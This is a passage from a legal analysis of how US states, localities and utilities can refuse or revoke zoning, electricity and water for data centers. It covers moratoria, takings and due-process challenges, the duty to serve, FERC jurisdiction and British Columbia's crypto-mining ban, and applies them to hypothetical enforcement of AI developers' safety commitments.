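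Local moratoria are much more common, though counts are rough. Linklaters (2026) reported in July that local governments had adopted more than 100. Jones Day gave the same figure that month for localities that had "adopted or considered" one, so the number in force may have been lower. It has probably grown since. KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers will try again to regulate data centers* (2026) reports that at least 18 Colorado cities and towns had moratoria by December. Most of the moratoria described here last six months to a year, but Memphis, where Elon Musk's SpaceXAI has built some of its largest data centers, chose a 135-day pause after its council rejected a full year.

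Voters have been even less welcoming than councils. On November 3, 2026, they favored limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot contests, according to Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. They approved 27 measures:

| Measure approved | Number | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Partial ban | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
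| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine |
| New zoning rules | 2 | Ohio |
| Voter approval of large projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin |
| Financial guarantees in return for tax breaks | 1 | Ohio |
| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Illinois |

Voters also defeated 13 measures that would have helped data centers or expressed support for them. Four would have rezoned residential land in Wilmington, Ohio, and one would have allowed data centers on a tract in Boulder City, Nevada. Seven of the 13 were non-binding, and 31 of the 40 results had legal force.

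The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal for extra review of certain developments. *From data centers to abortion* (Javaid, 2026) described Harwood as the only place that approved data centers, but the vote did not itself approve any. These contests were held where opponents or officials had put the question on the ballot, so the results overstate how hostile the average town is. They do show that voters are unlikely to punish a local government for refusing a data center.

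### How developers challenge a refusal

#### Lack of authority

A local government has only the powers its state gives it, so the first issue in a lawsuit is often whether any law allows a pause. Hill County, in rural North Texas, voted three to two in May 2026 to halt new data centers outside its towns for a year. RCM Hill, a company that planned to build on more than 800 acres there, sued in federal court for $100 million. According to the National Law Review's *Machines Fight Back* (2026), the company mainly argues that Texas counties have no general power to protect public welfare and may do only what a statute or the state constitution authorizes, and that neither authorizes a moratorium on development.

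The county's attorney had questioned the pause before the commissioners adopted it, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Texas county lifts data center moratorium amid pressure from developer lawsuit*. In early June the commissioners unanimously repealed it and replaced it with a checklist that requires builders to disclose details of a project's infrastructure, traffic and resource use. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the county's top official thought the checklist was legally sounder than the pause.

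According to a follow-up article in The National Law Review, the repeal appears to confirm that Texas counties lack broad power to halt projects. The repeal is weaker evidence than a ruling, because a rural county might retreat from a $100 million claim even if it expected to win. RCM Hill was asking for roughly 100 times the nearly $1 million it said it had spent on acquiring the land. The attorney's doubts are better evidence that the county lacked the power.

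Texas counties can still review projects. In July, a Hood County judge dismissed a suit by developers who claimed that two proposed data centers had received automatic approval (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026, *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers*).

Other states differ on whether local governments may impose moratoria. Pennsylvania's supreme court held in *Naylor v. Township of Hellam* (2001) that municipalities had no power to suspend development while they revised their plans. A North Carolina statute expressly allows temporary moratoria but requires local governments to explain why they need them.

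#### Improper adoption

A county with the power to restrict data centers may still use it incorrectly. The company ExoticRidge is challenging a ban in Hawkins County, Tennessee. Its lawyers at the Beacon Center argue that the ban amounts to zoning, and that the county passed it without the notice and public comment that zoning law requires.

This argument can defeat a ban, but the county can often fix the mistake by holding a hearing and voting again. The delay may help the builder more than the ruling does, because in some states the builder can file an application in the meantime and secure the right to build under the old rules.

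#### Exclusionary zoning

Some states bar localities from completely banning a lawful land use. Pennsylvania courts generally expect each municipality to allow every lawful business somewhere within its borders. Michigan's zoning statute forbids a total ban on a land use if there is a demonstrated need for it and a suitable place to put it.

A permanent ban is much more vulnerable to this argument than a one-year pause, which only delays the use. A size limit is also safer, since smaller data centers remain legal. The full bans that voters approved in November could face such challenges, depending on state law. Voter approval would not protect them, because state law generally binds local voters as well as the council.

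#### Vested rights

A builder with a vested right may finish its project under the old rules after a government changes them. In many states, a builder gets this right once it has a valid permit and has spent substantial money in reliance on it. In Texas and Washington, the right begins when the builder files an application.

North Carolina's statute generally protects projects that already hold certain approvals from a moratorium, unless there is an imminent threat to health or safety, so the amount a company has spent does not settle whether it is exempt. In Chatham County, a company planned a 750 MW project on land already zoned for heavy industry. It claimed that it had spent $11 million and held vested rights before the county imposed a 12-month moratorium (North State Journal, *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium*, 2026). A state judge exempted the company from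 the moratorium in September 2026 (Beck, *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From One-Year Ban*, 2026).

DC Blox paid about $23 million for two parcels beside Nashville's zoo and applied in May to build a data center there. In July the city adopted rules that barred a data center of that size so close to the zoo. A zoning official found that the company had vested rights under the old rules, but the Board of Zoning Appeals overruled him on December 3, according to NewsChannel 5's *Nashville Zoo gets zoning victory in fight against proposed data center*. The zoo had argued that DC Blox never obtained the approval it needed before the rules changed.

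#### Due process and equal treatment

The Fourteenth Amendment requires a fair procedure before a government deprives someone of property, and it forbids wholly arbitrary decisions. A company therefore has to identify a property right that it lost. Owning the land is not enough if its complaint is about a permit that the city was free to refuse.

In October 2026, Judge Eli Richardson dismissed all nine claims in DC Blox's federal suit against Nashville's moratorium, according to NewsChannel 5's *Federal judge dismisses DC BLOX's lawsuit over proposed Nashville data center*. He found that he could not assess the constitutional claims because the company had not made clear what property interest was at stake.

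DC Blox also complained that Nashville had treated another company, RadiusDC, more favorably. Richardson rejected the comparison because the two companies were in different positions. The moratorium covered zoning, grading and building permits but not trade permits (for work such as wiring and plumbing). He dismissed five further claims because they depended on Tennessee law, which he thought state courts should interpret. He acknowledged that DC Blox might feel it had received a "raw deal", but held that this alone did not give it a federal claim.

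Richardson allowed DC Blox to revise three of its claims, and he did not rule that the moratorium was lawful in every respect. The dispute was due back in federal court in the first week of December, according to Focal News' *Nashville Data Center Moratorium Lifts as Court and Zoning Hearings Converge* (2026).

#### Takings

The Fifth Amendment requires a government to pay for private property it takes, and a regulation can count as a taking even if the owner keeps the land. In *Penn Central* (1978), New York City refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower on top of it. The Supreme Court sided with the city after weighing how much the owner had lost, how far the rule upset the expectations behind the owner's investment, and the character of the government's action. In *Lucas* (1992), the Court added that a rule that eliminates all economically beneficial use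 of land is normally a taking, without any such weighing. RCM Hill relied on both theories against Hill County.

*Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) makes the *Lucas* theory very difficult to use against a moratorium. A planning agency had halted building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it worked out how to protect the lake. Landowners argued that they had lost all use of their property for that period. The Court ruled against them six to three, reasoning that land regains its value when a pause ends and that courts should normally apply the *Penn Central* factors. But it suggested that moratoria of more than a year might deserve special skepticism.

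RCM Hill might answer that it held rights to buy land, not the land. If those rights expired during the pause, the company would lose its whole interest even though the land recovered its value. But a company that pays for such rights before it has permits knows that the rules could change, which weakens its claim under *Penn Central*.

A builder who wins a takings claim gets compensation, not a permit. The threat of a claim is still serious for a small county, which may have to decide whether a year's delay is worth risking a judgment larger than its budget.

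#### Timing

Lawsuits are slow, so a one-year moratorium may end before a court decides whether it was legal. Builders therefore have an especially strong reason to seek a preliminary injunction, which suspends the moratorium during the case. In Missouri, companies linked to one developer won an injunction against Benton County's moratorium in October 2026. In November, another judge refused to suspend Springfield's moratorium because the company had not shown irreparable harm, according to KSMU's *Injunction denied in Springfield data center moratorium case* (2026).

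A government can also argue that the builder sued too early. One Michigan city has asked a federal judge to dismiss a challenge to its moratorium, arguing that a pause is not a final land-use decision (Goldberg 2026, *Mich. City Says Data Center Moratorium Suit Is Premature*). If that argument succeeds, a short moratorium may be almost impossible to challenge in federal court while it lasts. Builders could still go to state court, and could still claim that the locality never had the power to impose a pause.

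### When a state overrides its localities

A state legislature can override county restrictions that would otherwise stand. Under West Virginia's House Bill 2014, which became law in 2025, qualifying projects do not need county rezoning or special-use permits, and a local moratorium would have no effect on them.

Home rule may protect some cities, but courts often let the legislature prevail on matters of statewide concern. A state could easily argue that a campus drawing as much power as a large city is a statewide concern. A few states have also passed "right to compute" laws, which could further limit what localities may restrict.

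When a state overrides a county, control over land moves to the state but remains with government. West Virginia's environmental agency still decides on air and water permits, and the legislature could attach other conditions to the special status it grants. A state that has just removed local obstacles to attract data centers is unlikely to add such conditions. A developer that wanted to avoid conditions on its conduct would therefore have good reason to build there.

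States can also let both levels of government decide. New York's order does not affect local permits, so either the state or the locality can stop a project there by refusing approval.

### Case A, and why revocation is harder

Whether the county in Case A may pause approvals of data centers above 50 MW for a year depends mostly on which state it is in. In Texas it would face the same argument that Hill County retreated from. A Pennsylvania municipality would probably lose under *Naylor*, and a West Virginia county could not stop qualifying projects. In North Carolina the county could rely on a statute if it followed the required procedure and exempted the projects the statute protects.

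Where the county has authority, Case A should survive most challenges. The pause is short and leaves the land open to other uses, including smaller data centers. A shortage of water or power is also a conventional reason to plan before building. The county needs to carry out the study, because repeated extensions without progress on it would make the pause look like a ban. Nashville used its six-month moratorium to adopt permanent rules on the size and location of data centers, then let it expire on December 1.

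Case A stops every large project regardless of the developer's record, so the county cannot use it to enforce agreed terms. The county could offer an early exit to developers that accept safety conditions, but it would then be bargaining over individual permits, and the limits on exactions could apply.

A county's position is strongest before it issues a permit and much weaker once the building is finished. An applicant usually has no property right in a discretionary permit, but a company that already holds one does, so before revoking it the county must give the company notice and a hearing and prove that it violated the permit or the law. New zoning rules generally let existing buildings continue. The one-year moratorium that Memphis rejected, for example, would not have halted data centers already operating, according to CBS News' *Memphis fails to pass 1-year data center moratorium*.

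A builder refused a permit before construction may lose the cost of its plans and some of the land's value, but much more money is at stake once a site is built. Meta's investment in its Hyperion campus has reached $50 billion, and an owner forced to close such a site without a valid ground for revocation would have a strong takings claim under *Penn Central*. The claim is much weaker if the permit contained a lawful condition from the start and the owner broke it, because the owner never had a right to operate in breach. A government that wants to be able to close a data center over a developer's conduct therefore has to put that condition in the permit before construction begins.

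Major air permits and water discharge permits under federal environmental law last no more than five years, so a state can reconsider them at renewal, which is less drastic than revoking them. But the grounds for refusal are still environmental, and an old permit often stays in force while the agency considers a timely renewal application.

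## Power: utility service, grid connection and curtailment

A developer that has its land and permits still needs a utility to connect the site, which can take years for a campus of several hundred megawatts. The utility can also disconnect the campus once it is running. But utility law developed largely to stop monopolies from cutting off customers over disputes unrelated to the service, so it may be hard to withhold electricity from a developer for breaking its commitments.

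### From request to live connection

The builder first applies to the utility whose territory contains the site, says how much power it wants and by when, and usually pays for a study. The utility's engineers check whether the local lines and substations can carry the load. For a very large request, the regional grid operator (which runs the high-voltage network across one or more states) may also check whether the wider network needs upgrades. The builder then signs a service agreement, posts a deposit and waits while the utility builds a substation and sometimes a new line. The last step is energization, when the site starts to draw power.

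A state utility commission approves the tariff for large customers, any special contract that departs from it and, in many states, the new lines or power plants that a project needs. It rarely rules on a single connection, but refusing any of these approvals can stop or delay a data center. City-owned utilities and cooperatives can refuse more directly, because the council or board that runs the utility often sets the rates and decides how fast to add new load. A builder that is refused usually has no rival utility to turn to, so it must generate its own power or look for another site.

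Public utilities have already used this freedom against an unpopular kind of computing. Cheap hydropower drew cryptocurrency miners to Grant County, Washington. In 2018 the public utility there put them in a class of "evolving industries" and charged them more, saying they might fail or leave before they had paid for the equipment that served them. The miners sued and lost in federal court.

### The duty to serve

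A utility's monopoly comes with a duty to serve, which also forbids unjust discrimination between customers. The main exceptions to this duty are that a utility can delay a connection when it lacks the capacity, disconnect a customer that doesn't pay, and refuse to connect unsafe equipment. A utility that lacks capacity normally has to make reasonable efforts to expand. Courts have long held that a utility may not refuse service over a "collateral matter", such as a debt the customer owes for something other than power.

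A broken AI safety promise is a collateral matter in this sense. If a developer fails to test its model as promised, the utility still gets paid, the data center's wiring is still safe, and it draws the same amount of power. A utility that cut off service for that reason would breach its own legal duty, and the customer could complain to the state commission.

A legislature could add an exception to a utility's duty to serve by statute, because state law created the duty. Adding one by contract is harder, because a regulated utility generally can't insist on terms its tariff doesn't allow. The utility commission would have to approve those terms, and it has only the powers its statute grants.

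The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976). Civil rights groups had asked the federal electricity regulator to ban employment discrimination by the companies it supervised, citing its duty to act in "the public interest". The Court read that phrase narrowly, to mean plentiful power at reasonable prices, so the regulator could consider discrimination only where it affected matters such as what customers paid. The ruling doesn't bind state courts interpreting state statutes, but a state commission that wrote AI safety into an electricity tariff would face the same objection.

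Even a utility with a valid reason to cut off service has to follow a fair procedure. In *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978), the Crafts' house had two sets of meters, and they kept receiving two sets of bills. The city-owned utility cut them off five times, and its notices told them to pay but not how to dispute the charges. Tennessee law allowed a utility to end service only for cause, so the Supreme Court held that the Crafts had a property interest in keeping it. Before a cutoff, the utility had to tell customers how to contest a bill and let them meet an employee who could correct a mistake.

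An informal meeting is enough to resolve a billing error. A dispute over whether a developer followed its safety framework would need much more, because the facts are harder to establish and a mistake could cost billions of dollars. *Craft* applies to government bodies, including a state that orders a private utility to disconnect a customer, but not to a private utility acting on its own. A company still waiting for its first connection has a weaker claim than an existing customer.

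### Large-load tariffs and the AEP Ohio pause

Utilities worry about building for data centers that never arrive. If a utility spends hundreds of millions of dollars on lines and substations and the customer cancels, other customers may have to cover the cost. To limit this risk, large-load tariffs require minimum payments, deposits and exit fees.

AEP Ohio, a utility that serves the Columbus area, stopped taking on new data centers there in March 2023 because its transmission lines could not carry the load. The pause lasted until July 2025, and requests eventually passed 30,000 MW. The AI Now Institute lists the pause as a strong example for states that want to restrict data centers. But the utility imposed it itself, and lack of capacity is one of the traditional exceptions to a utility's duty to serve.

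The pause ended after Ohio's utility commission approved a tariff for new data centers above 25 MW. For up to 12 years, these customers must pay each month for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less. They must also show that they are financially sound and pay an exit fee if they cancel. Requests then fell to about 13,000 MW. Many builders had apparently been reserving power they might never need, and the tariff deterred them without anyone evaluating how they planned to use it.

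Data centers can challenge a tariff that singles them out, but the case is difficult. WilmerHale notes that courts usually uphold separate customer classes that have a rational basis, and that differences in the cost of service would probably suffice. The cost evidence is contested, since one industry-funded analysis found that large data centers may cover their full costs and even lower other customers' rates. A safety surcharge would be harder to defend than a cost-based one, because a developer's testing practices do not affect the cost of supplying the site.

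### Texas: emergency cutoffs and the 2026 halt

Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025, after years of worry about its grid's reliability. The law requires customers that draw 75 MW or more to pay for studies and connection costs, and to tell the utility if they have filed a duplicate request elsewhere in the state. Heatmap's *How Virginia, Texas, and Other States Are Starting to Regulate Data Centers* explains that many of the standards exist to check that a project is financially viable.

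SB 6 also includes what reporters have called a "kill switch". Sites that connect after 2025 must have equipment that allows their power to be cut at the grid operator's direction when it is ordering blackouts to prevent a wider collapse. Texas can thus require a data center to have the means of disconnection before it opens. But the law allows the switch to be used only in a grid emergency, and Texas would need a new statute to use it as a penalty. In less urgent conditions, according to WilmerHale, Texas may pay large customers to reduce their demand voluntarily.

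Texas's utility commission has been fairly accommodating about the details. In September 2026 it dropped a proposed non-refundable connection fee and gave projects more time to meet construction milestones, according to *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026).

By then Governor Greg Abbott had gone much further, directing the commission and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the state's grid, on August 3 to audit every data center seeking a connection. According to the National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, ERCOT responded the same day by suspending its first group study of large customers, known as Batch Zero, and halting energization approvals for data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. Projects outside ERCOT's territory and those that bring their own power are exempt, according to Jacobs's *Texas hits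 pause on 1,800 data center projects*.

The queue had grown to about 474,000 MW, more than five times the record demand on the Texas grid. That figure counts requests, many of which will never lead to a grid connection. When ERCOT sorted the projects in September, it conditionally placed 204 of them, totaling 66,400 MW, in its top tier and excluded 373 from the study.

Abbott's directive is the closest Texas has come to denying power because of a company's conduct. He issued it partly because data center companies had ignored a state survey on water and electricity use. Jacobs reports that only 28 of 377 firms had answered it. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas halts power grid connections for new data centers* (2026) quotes Abbott saying that any project that breaks the state's requirements "must be denied connection to the Texas grid". The audit covers each project's financing, power, water, effects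 on neighbors and ownership. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026) lists "controlling interests" under ownership, but lists no question about how a developer tests its models.

Companies answered once their connections were at stake. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that ERCOT told the commission in November it had received responses covering 93% of 465 projects. The two surveys covered different groups, so their response rates are not strictly comparable, but the large increase is still good evidence that a state can use grid access to get information. Filling in a questionnaire takes little effort, though, and a developer might resist far longer if the state wanted it to stop training a model.

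The legal basis for denials is much less clear. The National Law Review's *Texas Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending a Statewide Audit* notes that the directive specified what information to collect but not what a project needed to pass. Two similar projects could get opposite decisions without either developer knowing why, which would invite a due-process claim. A state that wanted to deny power over broken safety promises would first need to publish the standard it would apply.

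As of November 28, there was no public sign that the grid pause had ended. Press reports that it had ended confused it with a separate halt on environmental permits, which Abbott ordered in September and which ended in mid-November. ERCOT must submit two reports to the commission by December 10, and the commissioners plan to discuss them a week later. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised to keep approvals on hold until the legislature passes new laws.

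Texas is also drafting a standard connection contract and could later add other conditions to it. According to the National Law Review, the draft would let state staff audit large customers and let ERCOT reallocate a customer's transmission capacity in certain circumstances. The commission's staff has asked whether the contract should forbid customers from transferring it to another company. Such a ban would stop a customer from selling its right to connect to the grid, but it would probably not stop a host from renting the same computers to a different developer.

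### The federal boundary

The Federal Power Act of 1935 gives FERC authority over wholesale power sales and leaves retail sales and power plants to the states. This division limits states even when they act within their own field. In *Hughes v. Talen* (2016), the Supreme Court struck down a Maryland program because it interfered with a wholesale price. The program had promised a new power plant a fixed income in place of the price set by a federally supervised auction.

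It is unclear whether states or FERC should regulate a data center's grid connection, because a data center is a retail customer that connects directly to the high-voltage grid. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told FERC to write national rules for loads of 20 MW or more, according to the National Law Review's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026). Akin's *FERC Clears the Way for Co-Location* notes that the Energy Department considered these connections clearly within FERC's jurisdiction, but that FERC was reluctant to claim that much authority.

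FERC's June 2026 orders to six grid operators were a compromise. FERC claimed authority over transmission service and the studies behind it but declined to decide who controls the rest of the connection process, according to the Troutman Energy Report's *FERC orders regional grid operators to justify or reform tariff provisions* (2026). It preliminarily found the existing tariffs inadequate but did not change them. Instead, it asked the operators for better rules on five subjects, including studies, cost-shifting and service for customers willing to use less power on request.

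Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) reports that all six operators have since proposed new rules, which vary by region on costs, curtailment and whether a data center must bring its own power supply. FERC could still claim jurisdiction over the whole connection process in a later case, and a state that had blocked a high-voltage connection would then be interfering with a federal matter.

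In October, FERC rejected a plan by PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and Washington, D.C. The plan would have let large customers connect without matching new power supply if they agreed to curtailment, a temporary cut in their power, ahead of grid emergencies. FERC rejected it because it would "intrude on state jurisdiction over retail rates" and appeared to discriminate against large loads, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*. FERC commissioner David Rosner thought data centers without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers, but that state regulators should set the order, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. He wanted such cuts only when reliability required them and after voluntary reductions had been used up.

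A state could therefore require that data centers lose power first during a shortage without taking over a federal function. Rosner's reasoning gives much less support to a state cutting off one developer while power is plentiful.

The Federal Power Act bars FERC from ordering transmission directly to an ultimate consumer. If a state forbade its utilities to sell to a data center, the owner could not get FERC to order delivery from a distant power plant instead. This bar is one of the stronger protections for a state denial, although Congress could remove it.

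#### Bills that would move the line

Congress is mostly arguing about who should pay for data centers' electricity. The Ratepayer Protection Act, which passed the House 417 to 3 in September 2026, would require states to consider making data centers of at least 100 MW cover the added cost of the infrastructure they need. States could still reject the standard, so the bill would barely change the division of authority between them and the federal government. The Senate has not passed it, according to Saxena (2026), *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*.

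Representative Greg Landsman's No Harm Data Centers Act would greatly expand federal control over electricity rates by giving FERC "sole authority to approve rates and charges" for power that covered utilities supply to data centers above 50 MW. Landsman told an audience in December that Washington would not set the rates, but Saxena points out that this contradicts the bill's text. The bill would allow fines of up to $10 million a day and exempt cooperatives, city- and state-owned utilities and the federal Tennessee Valley Authority. In an April letter about grid costs, not this bill, the National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners had already argued that states have the tools they need, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Greg Landsman Wants Federal Rules on Data Center Power Costs* (2026).

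As Saxena and Broadband Breakfast describe them, the rate provisions concern price and do not expressly require a utility to serve anyone. A state might still argue that it could forbid a sale altogether. The developer would reply that a state cannot ban a sale that Congress told FERC to price, and that argument would be much stronger than it is today. The provisions would not change the legal position of city utilities and cooperatives, so a developer worried about denial would have a new reason to avoid them.

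A third measure became law on December 3, when President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. Saxena says the act prohibits utilities from shifting the added retail costs of data centers to other customers. AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* describes federal regulators requiring new data centers to plan to pay for the demand they add or to build their own supply. The act puts a federal rule into retail pricing, which Congress had mostly left to the states, but it does not give FERC sole authority over the rates.

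### British Columbia's rationing

The Canadian province of British Columbia has denied power to one kind of computing, cryptocurrency mining, because it thought the electricity had better uses. In December 2022 its cabinet told the provincial utilities commission to relieve BC Hydro, the publicly owned utility, for 18 months of its duty to serve new mines. The pause affected requests for about 1,400 MW from 21 projects. The energy minister, Josie Osborne, said mining used huge amounts of power around the clock and created very few jobs.

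Conifex, a forestry company that planned to supply computing sites for miners, challenged the order as unlawful discrimination between customers. BC Hydro's chief executive said in evidence that the company's projects would have used about 2.5 million megawatt-hours a year, enough for more than 570,000 apartments. In February 2024 Justice Michael Tammen of the province's supreme court ruled for the government, finding the pause reasonable and not unduly discriminatory. Conifex lost its appeal in 2025.

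In October 2025 British Columbia announced that it would make its ban on new grid connections for cryptocurrency mining permanent. It also said it would ration power to other large computing projects, with companies competing for 300 MW for AI and 100 MW for conventional data centers every two years. Traditional industries such as mineral mining and natural gas do not have to compete.

British Columbia went further than Ohio or Texas because it weighed the social value of what customers do with their electricity. A competition also makes it easy for the government to add a safety criterion, since it already has to choose among applicants. But the province still justified both measures by scarcity and applied them to whole classes of customers, so Conifex's loss had nothing to do with whether it had kept its promises.

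An American state could not copy the method in full. British Columbia owns its main utility, its cabinet has statutory power to direct the commission, and Conifex had no counterpart to the Fourteenth Amendment to rely on. Nebraska may be the closest match in ownership, since publicly owned utilities and cooperatives supply essentially all its electricity, but its legislature would probably have to narrow the utilities' duty to serve first.

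### Cutting power in Cases B and C

In Case B, where the state can revoke a site permit over a breach of a safety framework, the simplest way to restrict electricity is to make supply depend on the permit. A statute could require the utility to reduce or stop supply once the permit's suspension takes effect, after the hearing and appeal in the draft clause. This would create a new exception to the utility's duty to serve, and the utility would not have to evaluate safety tests.

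The state would also need to decide how much power to cut. Disconnecting a 1,000 MW campus would hurt every tenant, so the state might instead order the site to limit its draw to 600 MW. But the utility controls how much electricity enters the site, not which computers receive it, so the host could keep the developer running and switch off another tenant. The order would therefore have to require the host to reduce the developer's share, and the state would need the host's records to verify that it did.

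A large cutoff has to be gradual. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused data centers drawing about 1,500 MW to switch to backup power almost at once. Voltages rose, and grid operators had to bring them back down. A state that disconnected a campus with a similar load without notice could endanger other customers, and the campus would probably keep running for a while on its own generators.

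The state should also settle in advance who pays for the idle equipment. Under a tariff like AEP Ohio's, the customer owes minimum payments for years. A host that lost its power because of a tenant's breach would argue that the state had released it from these payments, which could leave households with the cost. The tariff or permit should require the payments to continue.

Case C, in which a state forbids every utility to serve one named developer, has fewer of these safeguards. The legislature could override the duty to serve by statute. A governor who tried to do this by letter, as Abbott did, would have a weaker position, especially against city utilities and cooperatives outside the commission's control. The commission would need a statute that covers AI safety, for the reasons in *NAACP*. Because the state would be ordering the cutoff, an existing customer would be entitled to notice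 and a hearing under *Craft* even if its utility were private.

A ban that names only the developer could miss any campus where a host holds the electricity account. If the state extended the ban to every site the developer uses, it would conflict with the hosts' long-term power contracts. The Constitution's Contract Clause limits laws that substantially impair existing contracts, although courts allow some that serve a significant public purpose.

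Case C is stronger on the federal boundary than it first appears, because it regulates which customers a utility may sell to at retail, an area FERC has repeatedly left to the states. The state would lose that advantage if it ordered a transmission company to refuse service or tried to keep power from leaving the state, as New Hampshire did in *New England Power* (1982). The state's reasons could also matter, as they did when states halted new nuclear plants on economic grounds. A state with a real shortage could refuse new load for reasons familiar to courts, but it would also have to refuse the developer's better-behaved rivals.

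## Water: supply, sewer service and withdrawal permits

Water systems usually belong to a city, a county or an authority that several towns created, so local officials can deny a data center water more directly than they can deny it electricity from a private company. In some states, though, a city that sells water has the same duty to serve as a private utility.

### Treated water, sewers and wells

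Governments can withhold treated water, sewer capacity or the right to draw from a river or aquifer. The local utility's board or city council usually decides on treated water. Private water companies have less say over the project. In California, they check whether they have enough supply and treatment capacity and report the result to the city or county, which makes the final decision on the data center, according to the California Water Association's *What You Need to Know About Data Centers & Water*.

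Sewer capacity can run out even where drinking water is plentiful. The same utility often provides both services, but one treatment plant may serve a dozen towns. Evaporative cooling sends relatively little water to the sewer. A county study in Montana found that about 80% of the cooling water evaporates, as Kidston reports in *Missoula County releases data center study, considers next steps*. The rest can contain antifreeze, corrosion inhibitors and chemicals that kill bacteria, so a sewer utility may object to the water's contents as well as its volume.

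Most western states require an official to approve a new well or a change in the use of an existing right to river water or groundwater. A builder that a city has refused water may be able to buy a farmer's right instead, if the official approves the new use. In New Mexico that official is the State Engineer. In August 2026 a conservation group petitioned the state's supreme court over a well supporting Project Jupiter, a data center under construction in the south of the state. The group alleged that the well had pumped more than 100 million gallons since April, according to KANW's *New Mexico data center water use could soar in coming years* (2026). The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Sporhase v. Nebraska* (1982) that groundwater is an article of interstate commerce, which limits states' control over it.

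Many of these bodies could refuse a data center solely because water is scarce. The Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) reports that two-thirds of data center construction since 2022 has been in areas with high water stress.

### Cooling with less water

A builder can make a refusal of water less of a threat by choosing closed-loop or air cooling. In 2025, for example, Tucson refused to supply water to a campus called Project Blue, and the builder switched to air cooling.

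A data center with closed-loop cooling can still use a lot of water. Bean (2026), in *Water and Datacenters*, a presentation to New Mexico legislators, explained that the term describes how heat leaves the servers. The liquid that picks up the heat stays in a sealed pipe, but something has to cool that liquid, and it may be a water-intensive evaporative tower. A utility should therefore ask for the expected peak demand in gallons instead of relying on the label.

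Even a data center with fully dry cooling needs some water for its staff, its fire sprinklers and the first filling of its pipes, so a utility that refused all service could keep one without a well from opening. But the utility has a harder time claiming that it has no water to spare when the builder asks for less.

Michigan's tax break for large data centers requires them to connect to a municipal water system, according to Bridge Michigan. A project that the local utility turns away could lose the tax break even if it needs little water.

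### Refusing service to control growth

In the 1960s Boulder, Colorado, marked out an area beyond its borders where it intended to be the only supplier of water and sewer service, so that it could control growth there. It made agreements that kept other suppliers out and opposed a water company's application to serve part of the area. When landowners later proposed houses on about 79 acres there, Boulder refused to serve them because the houses did not fit its growth policy or the plan it had adopted with the county. It did not claim to be short of water, and had already extended service to neighboring developments.

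The Colorado Supreme Court ruled for landowners in *Robinson v. City of Boulder* (1976). The court held that Boulder had become a public utility in the area by making itself the only supplier, and that it could refuse service only for utility-related reasons, such as a lack of water.

Seven years later a California appeals court let Santa Rosa do much the same thing. A builder wanted to put 66 houses on farmland outside the city, beside one of its main sewer lines. Santa Rosa still had sewer capacity, but it refused the connection because building beyond undeveloped land went against a plan for compact growth that the city and county had adopted in 1967. In *Dateline Builders, Inc. v. City of Santa Rosa* (1983), the court held that this was a reasonable way to carry out the plan. It added that officials may decline to extend service as long as they do not act for personal gain or "in a wholly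 arbitrary or discriminatory manner".

Both cities had a joint plan with their county, so a plan alone does not explain the different results. The courts disagreed about whether a city that sells a service has the same duties as a private utility. The Colorado court held Boulder to those duties because the city had monopolized service in the area. California still treats a city that runs a utility as a city, and a builder has to give a reason for treating it like a private company.

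The other difference is who controlled the land. Boulder County had the final say over the Colorado project. Its zoning allowed the houses, and its planning staff thought they fitted the joint plan, so the city of Boulder was using water to get around the county. In California, the land was still zoned for farming and the builder had met none of the county's 24 conditions. Santa Rosa was enforcing a policy it shared with the county. The Colorado court did not decide whether a plan could excuse a city from serving land the city itself controls.

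California courts have since extended *Dateline*. In *Getz v. Pebble Beach Community Services District* (1990), an appeals court let a sewer district refuse connections to senior housing as a class because the local land-use plan did not include it. California Planning & Development Report describes another ruling that cited *Dateline* in allowing a city to use water service to manage growth.

All these disputes were about what someone wanted to build and where, so even *Dateline* gives little direct support for refusing a data center because its tenant skipped a safety test.

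### Ypsilanti: a refusal without zoning power

In Ypsilanti Township, Michigan, local officials turned to water because they had no control over the land. The University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory, a federal nuclear weapons laboratory, plan a $1.25 billion computing center there. Because the university is public, it is exempt from local zoning and pays no property tax. The center would draw 50 MW at first and up to 100 MW later. The university calls it a research hub, not a commercial data center, and lists medicine, energy and climate science among its uses. But Los Alamos would use 90% of it, according to Truthout's *Critics Call Michigan Data Center a "Trojan Horse" for Nuclear Research*, and its work there would include modeling how the country's nuclear weapons age.

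The Ypsilanti Township board declared on March 31, 2026 that it opposed the project. On April 15 it asked the Ypsilanti Community Utilities Authority, which serves about 330,000 people in 12 municipalities, to stop providing water to data centers for a year. The resolution listed six analyses for the utility to complete before lifting the pause, including studies of financial and environmental risks, according to The Eastern Echo's *New Ypsilanti Township data center resolution requests moratorium on local resources* (2026).

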